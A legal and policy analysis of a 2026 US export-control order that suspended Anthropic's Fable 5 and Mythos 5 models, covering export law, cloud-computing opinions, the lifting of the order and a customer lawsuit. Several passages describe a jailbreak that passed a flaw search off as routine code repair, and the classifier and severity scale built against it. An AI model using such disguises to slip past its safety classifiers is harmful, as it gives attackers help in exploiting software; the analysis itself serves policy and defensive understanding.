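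Mayer Brown also points out that ECRA defines "technology" as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Lutnick's letter did not identify the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The EAR's definition mentions "models" as a form that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and presumably meant things like engineering models.

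Because the letter did not explain how using a model exports it, commentators have had to work out what the department thought it was controlling. Rozenshtein's article distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, or any access to the running model. These lead to very different results for a foreign engineer on a work visa at Anthropic, a user in Toronto, and a foreign student in Boston. The table assumes that BIS has validly required a license for whatever is controlled.

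| | Weights | Dangerous outputs | Any use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic | License needed to work directly with the weights, but not to send prompts | License needed for answers that contain controlled technology | License needed for every prompt |
| User in Toronto | No license needed | License needed for those answers, as exports to Canada | License needed for every prompt |
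| Foreign student in Boston | No license needed | License needed for those answers, as exports to the student's home country | License needed for every prompt |

**The weights.** Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself. An engineer who can open the file has received something real. The user in Toronto and the student in Boston never receive it. (If a cloud company copied the weights to a data center in Canada, that copy would be an export, but the company would be the one making it.)

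Even the engineer might not need a license if a court classified the weights as object code rather than technology. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, and weights somewhat resemble it because a machine can run them but a person can't read them.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain models but not access to them, so it would not have affected ordinary users. Just Security quotes the Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Although the department had disowned the rule, the control on weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He used a broader theory instead.

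Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer from the model might count as technology. If Fable explains how to build a tool for cyberattacks, and the EAR control the information needed to build that tool, then Anthropic has sent controlled technology to the user. This theory avoids the argument about releases, since the user plainly receives the answer. If the answer is a program in source code, the deemed-export rule also covers it. An engineer who tests the model with its safeguards off would probably see more such answers than a user in Toronto or Boston.

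But most answers, such as help with a student's essay, contain no controlled technology, and the EAR does not cover information that is already published. On this theory, the department could require Anthropic to block certain answers to foreigners. To justify blocking all answers, Rozenshtein writes, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough, a factual question on which the company and the government disagreed. The Harvard essay adds that the letter named no particular outputs or controlled items, and argues that access to answers the model has not yet produced is only potential access.

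The version in which **any use** of the model counts as an export is the only one that covers everyone the letter covered. The department's second letter, of June 26, used the same approach. Axios quotes it as lifting the license requirement for exports of "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" to listed organizations, which suggests that the department considered giving an organization access to be an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that officials were taking rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item and applying them to a service that people can call at any time.

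### BIS's own opinions on cloud computing

The department's theory is hard to reconcile with three letters in which BIS told companies how it applies the EAR to cloud computing. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on the letters and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

In its opinion of January 13, 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also told the provider that it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer created data on the computers and then exported it, BIS did not consider the provider the exporter.

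The 2011 opinion concerned foreign IT staff at a cloud provider who could see controlled data that customers had stored there. BIS concluded that the provider needed no deemed-export licenses for them because it was not the exporter of its customers' data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The opinion does little to help Anthropic's foreign engineers, because the weights belong to Anthropic and not to its customers. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) explains that access to controlled technology other than customers' content could still require a license.

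The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the Fable case. A company asked about customers who use software on its servers without downloading it. BIS replied that a foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a spreadsheet and gets it back with corrections is doing almost exactly what BIS described. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

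The student in Boston has an even stronger argument. The exemption for object code lets a company give a foreign student in the United States a complete working copy of an ordinary program without a deemed-export license, so it would be strange to require one when the student only uses a program that stays on the company's servers.

The Harvard essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia expressly cover certain "cloud-based services". The Treasury acts under a different statute, which lets the President regulate many kinds of transactions besides exports but exempts informational materials. The essay doubts that the department can apply the Treasury's broad reading to the EAR.

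The essay also offers Anthropic a defense that seems weaker, which is that the EAR exempt software that is already widely available. Fable had many users, but BIS's 2016 rule counts something as published only if it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and Fable's users never had a copy to pass on.

### The case for the department

The cloud opinions leave the department some room to treat access to a model differently. BIS said in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that requested that opinion supplied processing power for customers' own data and said it could not see what programs they were running. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the knowledge in the model's answers and uses classifiers to read requests.

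Both opinions also make an exception for technology. In 2009 BIS wrote that a provider would be subject to the EAR if it sent customers nonpublic technical data or technical assistance, such as instructions or consulting, to teach them how to use the service. In 2014, just before ruling out an export of software, it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". A model that explains how to exploit a flaw is closer to a consultant than to a rented computer, so the department can argue with some merit that it never promised to exempt such answers from control. That argument supports a control on dangerous outputs, but it does little to explain why an ordinary task such as correcting a spreadsheet would be an export.

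To cover every use, the department needs an argument about the model as a whole. The best candidate is based on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what makes the model valuable, the department could argue that access gradually releases the technology. Hoefer notes press reports that officials feared a group linked to China would distill Mythos, although those reports relied on a single source.

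The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, which is exempt even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backward from it to something like the source code. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose to exempt object code and has made no such choice about models. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it is a reason to limit heavy users. The student in Boston who asks Fable twenty questions a day has not received the model in any ordinary sense.

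The department can also point out that BIS has restricted remote use by nationality before. The 2009 opinion describes a license exception for exported computers that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. But that restriction applied only to computers that had been exported, and BIS declined to apply it to cloud services that could not tell which machine a user was reaching, because doing so would have been impractical. Anthropic had a similar problem telling its users apart in June 2026, and the department made no such allowance.

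Judges often defer to the executive branch on national security, and ECRA limits how far courts can review what BIS does. The practical reason for caution, according to Hoefer, is that nobody can "un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess a finding that the GRU might use Fable to attack American networks. But the meaning of "release" in a regulation is a more ordinary legal question, on which the department would have to explain why it seems to have taken the opposite position in its own earlier letters.

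The texts give the department good support for controlling weights and an arguable case for controlling some outputs. Its case for controlling all use is weak, most clearly for use by foreigners inside the United States.

### The bill on remote access

Congress had been working on this gap before the order. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Latham & Watkins gives the vote as 369 to 22. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

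The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If a model counts as an item, this would cover the user in Toronto and the student in Boston. It would usually cover the engineer too, who is unlikely to work in the same place as the server. The bill would also add remote access to § 4813(a)(15), the general power to send is-informed letters.

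Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced a companion bill, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models remotely on American chips. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the department lacked the power it used in June.

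The bill suggests, but does not prove, that current export-control law does not cover remote access. Its sponsors were talking mainly about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, not about people who use a finished model. One supporter, Representative Gabe Amo, said only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves open whether they cover it implicitly. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Still, the law's text would have to change in more than a dozen places to include remote access, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "export" already included it.

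Even if the bill became law, it would not fix every legal defect in the June order. The department would still have to show that the agencies had identified an emerging technology, or that a risk tied to a few countries justified a worldwide rule. Latham & Watkins expects that BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items and users need a license. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote, and PolicySoup's tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists it as still there.

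BIS does not appear to have published a rule on access to models since the order. The interim final rule of November 2026 targeted remote access to GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, rather than access to models. Kessler said in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could put models above a stated technical threshold into a holding category, 0Y521, so that every developer would know what concerned the government.

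## How the Commerce Department lifted the order

Lutnick ended the June order with two letters to Anthropic. On June 26, he exempted some users of Mythos 5 from the license requirement, and on June 30, he ended the requirement for both models. He addressed both to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, who had met with Lutnick and other senior officials during the talks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Its sources also said that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed the government's security concerns.

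### The letter of June 26

Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He listed the partners in an annex. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies, but did not name them. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, according to Wingrove and Metz. Many of those firms therefore probably had to keep waiting.

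The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic. Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on license applications, an ordinary license to release technology to a company also covers its permanent foreign staff. The department therefore followed a familiar licensing practice, although it did not issue a license.

Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He wrote that the other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Read literally, this allowed a foreign engineer at Anthropic to use Mythos with its cybersecurity safeguards off, but not Fable, the same model with the safeguards on. That makes more sense if the department cared mainly about who the users were than if it was worried about weak safeguards.

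The exemption was also easy to revoke. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change" and to revise the list of organizations at any time. A hospital or power company on the list could therefore lose access without doing anything wrong.

### The new classifier

While the talks went on, Anthropic trained a safety classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Researchers had used it to present a search for security flaws as ordinary repair work. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which is not in Anthropic's announcement. The company said that in the few cases that get through, the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

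Blocked requests go to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as with Fable's other classifiers. Opus could match what Fable did in Amazon's report, so a blocked user may get much the same answer unless Opus refuses. The classifier is most useful if someone tries the technique on unfamiliar code, where Fable might find flaws that Opus would miss.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Some increase was hard to avoid. The technique worked because it resembled normal code repair, so a classifier that catches it will also flag some genuine repairs. A list that Anthropic published after Fable's return includes debugging and fixing known flaws among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block.

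The same list partly supports the officials who wanted a fix. It treats developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable should refuse, and in one of Amazon's tests Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had said that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk on the list, and Fable allows much of it. The exploit code may have been trivial, since much weaker models could write it too, but Anthropic still meant to block that kind of output.

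The 99% figure covers one technique, so it does not show how Fable would respond to a request disguised another way. The best outside check was testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers praised both the old and new safeguards, which makes it harder to argue that the new classifier made an unsafe model safe.

### The letter of June 30

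On June 30, Lutnick wrote to Brown that a license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter also covered deemed exports. Lutnick relied on an updated evaluation of the risk of diversion and on three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists. Anthropic announced more detailed promises the same day. It did not organize them under Lutnick's headings, but they correspond roughly as follows.

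| Commitment in the letter | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | A team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and a program through which researchers can submit new ones |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early government access to major new models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to assist the testers, computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard |
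| Inform the government of malicious activity | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before their publication |

The commitments go well beyond repairing Fable. Anthropic offered early access to any model that "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, which presumably includes most of its future flagship models. No law required this, and an executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework for such access and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Some of the commitments continued older work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

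Lutnick reserved the right to impose the license requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This gave the department no new legal power, because it could have tried to send another is-informed letter anyway. But Lutnick was telling Anthropic that it had to keep its promises to continue selling the models abroad. If BIS had written the promises into a license, Anthropic would have had a definite text to comply with. Spencer Fane notes that the terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

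The law firm also points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In their June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members had asked what criteria would lead the department to withdraw its requirement. Just Security had suggested that the department publish the steps needed to remove the threat. Public criteria would also have helped other developers, because the June 30 letter bound only Anthropic and gave the others no standard to meet.

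The department also imposed and lifted the controls without notifying the businesses that depended on the models or asking for their views. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which contracts usually give credits, but shorter than those that might justify termination. It advises customers to have AI vendors promise prompt notice of any is-informed letter.

Anthropic reopened Fable worldwide on July 1. Subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7 and had to buy credits after that.

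### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no common way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

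An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. The assessor may assign a higher level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

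Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that allowed a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that produces the same result today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By this logic, Amazon's bypass would score very low, because other public models could identify the same flaws. Scoring the technique on unfamiliar code would require more tests, but with the scale, both sides would have known which ones to run.

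The scale's design also favors Anthropic's side of the argument, because it measures a jailbreak against other tools rather than against what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic offers the scale as a shared way for companies and governments to describe how severe a jailbreak is. For the most serious jailbreaks, such as one in active use against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It does not propose a level at which a government should suspend a model, and a government would probably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

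### Applying for a license

Lutnick's original letter allowed Anthropic to seek relief from the order by applying for a license. Under Part 750, BIS examines the item, its intended use and the reliability of everyone involved. The departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. If they disagree, the decision moves up through a series of committees. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days.

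| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS approves, announces that it intends to deny, or refers the application to other agencies | 9 days | 9 |
| The other agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 days | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 days | 53 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days | 58 |
| The committee votes | 11 days | 69 |
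| A dissenting agency appeals to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 days | 74 |
| The board decides | 11 days | 85 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the President | 5 days | 90 |

An agency that gives no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days loses its say in the decision, so one department can't block an application by ignoring it. But the whole process can take more than 90 days, because some delays don't count toward the limit, such as time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or checking a foreign recipient.

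When BIS intends to deny an application, it must notify the company in writing of the legal basis and of any changes that would allow BIS to reconsider. As far as national security permits, it must also give the specific considerations behind its decision. The company has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS reverses its decision. Anthropic complained in June that it had not received this kind of explanation.

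There is no public sign that Anthropic applied for a license. Its June 30 account describes two weeks of close work with the government and mentions no application, though a company could file one without announcing it. Lutnick's letters also removed the license requirement, first for some users and then for all, rather than granting a license. An application covering all of Fable's public users would have been hopeless, but Anthropic could have named every recipient in one covering only its own foreign engineers or the members of Project Glasswing. Even so, negotiation was probably the better choice, because the talks ended the whole order in 18 days, while the ordinary review could take 39 days even if every agency agreed.

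A license would not have been much more secure than the June 30 letter, because BIS can revoke any license, in whole or in part, without notice.

### Appealing to the Under Secretary

Anthropic could probably also have appealed against the order itself. The BIS appeal rules in Part 756 do not exclude is-informed letters by name. They do bar appeals against decisions about removing companies from certain restricted lists. Those lists belong to Part 744 of the EAR, where Harvard Law Review also places the June order, which suggests that the rules left out is-informed letters deliberately.

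The rules require an action "taken by BIS", and the department could have objected that the letter did not qualify because Lutnick, who heads the whole department, signed it. That would have been awkward to maintain because Kessler, the Under Secretary who would have decided the appeal, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global reported. He also spoke of is-informed letters as something that "we issue".

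Anthropic had until July 27 to appeal. It would have had to submit a full written case and could have requested an informal hearing, which Kessler was free to refuse. He would then have had to give his reasons in writing; the June 12 letter gave few. But to grant the appeal, Kessler would have had to reverse his superior on a decision that he later defended before Congress.

A business that lost Fable could arguably have filed an appeal as well. One customer sued instead.

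### Better safeguards or a bargain

By the administration's account, the order worked. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Eighteen days later, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique, and government researchers had tested it. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

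The classifier may well explain why Fable came back on June 30 and not earlier, but it can't explain the release of Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity safeguards were off by design. Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 first, for a list of organizations, even though it was the less protected product. Four days later he ended the license requirement for every foreigner who might receive it. The department must have relied on something other than a better classifier for Mythos 5, most likely Anthropic's control over who got the model and the company's promises to cooperate.

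Officials also seem to have settled for less than they first wanted. According to press accounts in mid-June, they demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls that standard unattainable and warns that it may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. The department lifted the order even though Anthropic continued to say that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

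Anthropic had strong reasons to make concessions. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in a May funding round (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off at will. The order's legal basis was novel, as Mayer Brown points out, but Anthropic could not easily wait for a court to rule on it while its newest models were offline. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

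Anthropic was at least partly willing to make these concessions. On the night of the order, it had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. It had its own reasons to want a common scale for jailbreaks, and it might have offered early testing of its next models without any order.

Still, the evidence fits a bargain better than a technical fix. The department obtained promises about future models that were unrelated to Amazon's technique, and made continued sales of Fable and Mythos depend on them. Its influence over who could use Mythos also outlasted the license requirement. On June 30, when Anthropic no longer needed a license to serve anyone, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access to Mythos for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

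## The customer lawsuit and what a court could do

Anthropic responded to the June order by negotiating, but one of its customers sued the government. On June 23, 2026, while both models were still offline, Legion LegalTech Corp. filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Legion's drafting and case-management software for lawyers depends on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company whose software team includes Canadians working in Canada. *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) calls the company Canadian. Either way, Lutnick's letter covered the developers in Canada, because under the department's theory Anthropic exported the models there by letting them send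 prompts.

In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond three statutes: ECRA; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency; and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets the basic rules for federal agencies. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and to block it in the meantime with a preliminary injunction.

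Lutnick ended the license requirement a week later, and Legion dropped the suit by the end of July. Its law firm connects the two events in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, and until it does, a plaintiff can withdraw the case by filing a short notice and can refile it later. Legion could probably bring the same claims if the department reimposed the controls.

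Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." (Shutzer also helped write Spencer Fane's criticism of the June 30 letter, so the firm had represented a party to the dispute it was commenting on.) A judge would have had to settle several other questions before reaching that one.

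### Suing over an order to someone else

A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, which means showing a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling would probably fix. A company bound directly by an order rarely has trouble showing this. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the government regulates someone other than the plaintiff, because the injury then depends on how that other party reacts.

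Customers can still meet the test. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, discusses the administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China. She notes that courts accept economic injury from higher prices or reduced output, and that customers can challenge a tax on their supplier. Similarly, in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of California emission rules that bound only carmakers, because rules that push carmakers toward electric vehicles predictably reduce fuel sales.

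Legion's Canadian developers had the simpler argument, because the order barred Anthropic from serving them without a license. Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from users the order covered. The department might have argued that cutting them off was Anthropic's choice, but the department's officials had asked for a complete withdrawal that same day.

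It was less certain that a ruling would fix the injury. Anthropic was not a party, so the judge could not have ordered it to serve Legion. When The Next Web asked about the lawsuit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Even if a customer won an injunction, a company in the middle of negotiations might well keep a model offline for a few more days rather than reopen it over the government's objection. Still, Anthropic clearly wanted its models back on sale, and that would probably have been enough for standing.

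### What ECRA leaves to the courts

Most people who sue a federal agency rely on the APA. It lets a court set aside an action that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means the agency failed to give good reasons based on evidence. The second ground would have suited Legion, since Lutnick's letter reportedly contained few facts. But section 4821 of ECRA exempts what officials do under that statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

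Legion could have replied that the exemption protects only actions *under* ECRA, not an order that ECRA doesn't authorize. A judge would probably have rejected this argument, because it would let any plaintiff escape the exemption by alleging that BIS had misread the statute.

The IEEPA claim had a different weakness, which was that Lutnick relied on ECRA instead. Before ECRA, Congress several times let the older export statute lapse, and presidents kept the export rules in force through orders under IEEPA, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (2020) recounts. IEEPA exempts informational materials, which is attractive to a company that has lost access to a model's answers, but a court could hardly strike down Lutnick's order for exceeding IEEPA powers he did not use.

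Courts still recognize one claim without the APA, that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers, not just made an ordinary legal mistake, and must have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory", in the formula that Dong quotes.

The Supreme Court emphasized how narrow ultra vires review is in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a private landowner had challenged a license to store nuclear waste. They could not sue under the ordinary review statute because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, so they argued that the commission had no power to grant the license. The Court rejected this argument and compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It also ruled out ultra vires claims where a statute provides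 another adequate route to court or forecloses all other forms of judicial review.

The department could have argued under that last exception that Congress wanted no review at all, since it had removed APA review. But section 4821 does not bar all review, because it lists provisions of the APA and does not mention other kinds of lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above the one where Legion sued, has also considered two ultra vires claims against the Commerce Department under ECRA, but that was in 2022, before the nuclear waste case.

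Commerce won both cases. FedEx objected that the department could penalize it for helping someone violate the export rules even if it did not know about the violation. Judge Millett (2022) wrote the opinion upholding the department's position. The court relied on the statute's text, earlier cases and deference on national security, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022). The other plaintiff, Changji Esquel, ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Citing human rights abuses, Commerce had put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. Judge Katsas (2022) considered its claim that the department had broken "clear and mandatory legal limits". The court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation (2022).

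Dong thinks both companies failed because neither could point to a specific command that BIS had violated. She contrasts their cases with the chip payments, because ECRA explicitly states that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a license application. Legion needed an equally explicit command. The closest candidate is § 4817's interagency process for identifying an emerging technology, which the department had apparently skipped.

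That was Legion's best argument, but it had two weaknesses. Section 4817 sets a condition for using a power, which a judge might not regard as a "specific prohibition". Lutnick had also cited the military-intelligence rule, so Legion would have had to defeat that ground too.

The weakest part of the department's case was its theory that answering a prompt is an export. This weakness would have been of limited help to Legion, because under the ultra vires test the department wins if the word "export" is merely ambiguous. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that agencies relying on broad terms such as "national security" are now more open to challenge. But the Court based its decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, which do not apply to actions under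 ECRA. A judge might have followed the reasoning anyway, though the FedEx decision weighs against that.

Constitutional claims would have avoided much of this. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a court will read a statute as barring such claims only if Congress was very explicit, and Dong concludes that ECRA does not bar them. MLex's summary of Legion's complaint lists no constitutional claim. Legion could not have just relabeled its existing arguments as constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution.

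The obvious constitutional claim for Legion to make was a denial of due process, since nobody gave it notice or a hearing. Being only a customer would have badly weakened that claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had decided to stop paying a nursing home for the care of its residents, many of whom would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Legion's position was much the same. A free speech claim might have worked better, as it did for the American WeChat users who won an injunction in 2020.

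### Getting an injunction in time

Legion couldn't wait for a final judgment, which often takes a year or more. To get a preliminary injunction under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

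Even this procedure was slower than the June talks. The local rules in Washington give the other side a week to respond to a motion for a preliminary injunction. If Legion had filed its motion with the complaint, the government's response would have been due on June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the order. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, but would apply essentially the same test with even less evidence.

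Courts do not usually count financial losses as irreparable. The D.C. Circuit makes an exception when the losses threaten the existence of a business, which probably explains why Legion chose the word "existential". Legion would have needed evidence, such as canceled contracts or a payroll it could not meet. Alexi, another legal software company, failed to show irreparable harm in December 2025, when it sought emergency relief after losing access to updated legal data from its supplier Fastcase. Proskauer reports that the judge found Alexi's predicted loss of revenue and customers "too speculative" and insufficiently corroborated.

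Legion's timeline was a serious problem for its case. It had run its business without Fable 5 until three days before the order, and it could still use older Claude models afterward. The government would surely have asked how Fable had become indispensable so quickly. Legion's argument about the pace of AI progress partly answered this, but its competitors had lost Fable too.

When the government is the defendant, judges consider the hardships and the public interest together. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court let the Navy continue sonar training that might injure whales, largely because senior officers had explained why they needed it. Here the government would have invoked foreign military intelligence. Legion could have answered with unusually good evidence that the shutdown was bad for security. It could have cited the security professionals' open letter and The Next Web's report that the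 UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them.

Legion would probably still have lost the motion. Its evidence on the public interest was good, but a judge who doubted that Legion could win an ultra vires claim would have had little reason to weigh the other factors.

### Evidence the plaintiff cannot see

If the government had classified reasons for the order, it could have asked to show them to the judge alone. It could also have invoked the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A successful claim normally removes the evidence from the case, so neither side can use it. Sometimes the case cannot continue without that evidence.

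This secrecy has limits. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before it lost its property, but that the government did not have to disclose the classified evidence. This precedent could have helped Anthropic. Legion would again have faced the obstacle of *O'Bannon*, because the government had taken nothing from it directly.

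Judges also differ in how far they will accept the government's account of a security risk. In Anthropic's separate litigation over its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, a California judge found no credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's security concerns, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The D.C. Circuit would have heard Legion's appeal.

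A plaintiff in this position is usually better off arguing about the law than about the danger. The government may have classified evidence that a Russian intelligence unit was using Fable, but that evidence has no bearing on what "export" means in a public regulation.

### Who would have got Fable back

If Legion had won, *Trump v. CASA* (2025) would have limited the injunction it could get. In that case, which was about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block an order for everyone. Until then, a judge might have issued one. Now a judge may give each plaintiff complete relief but should go no further.

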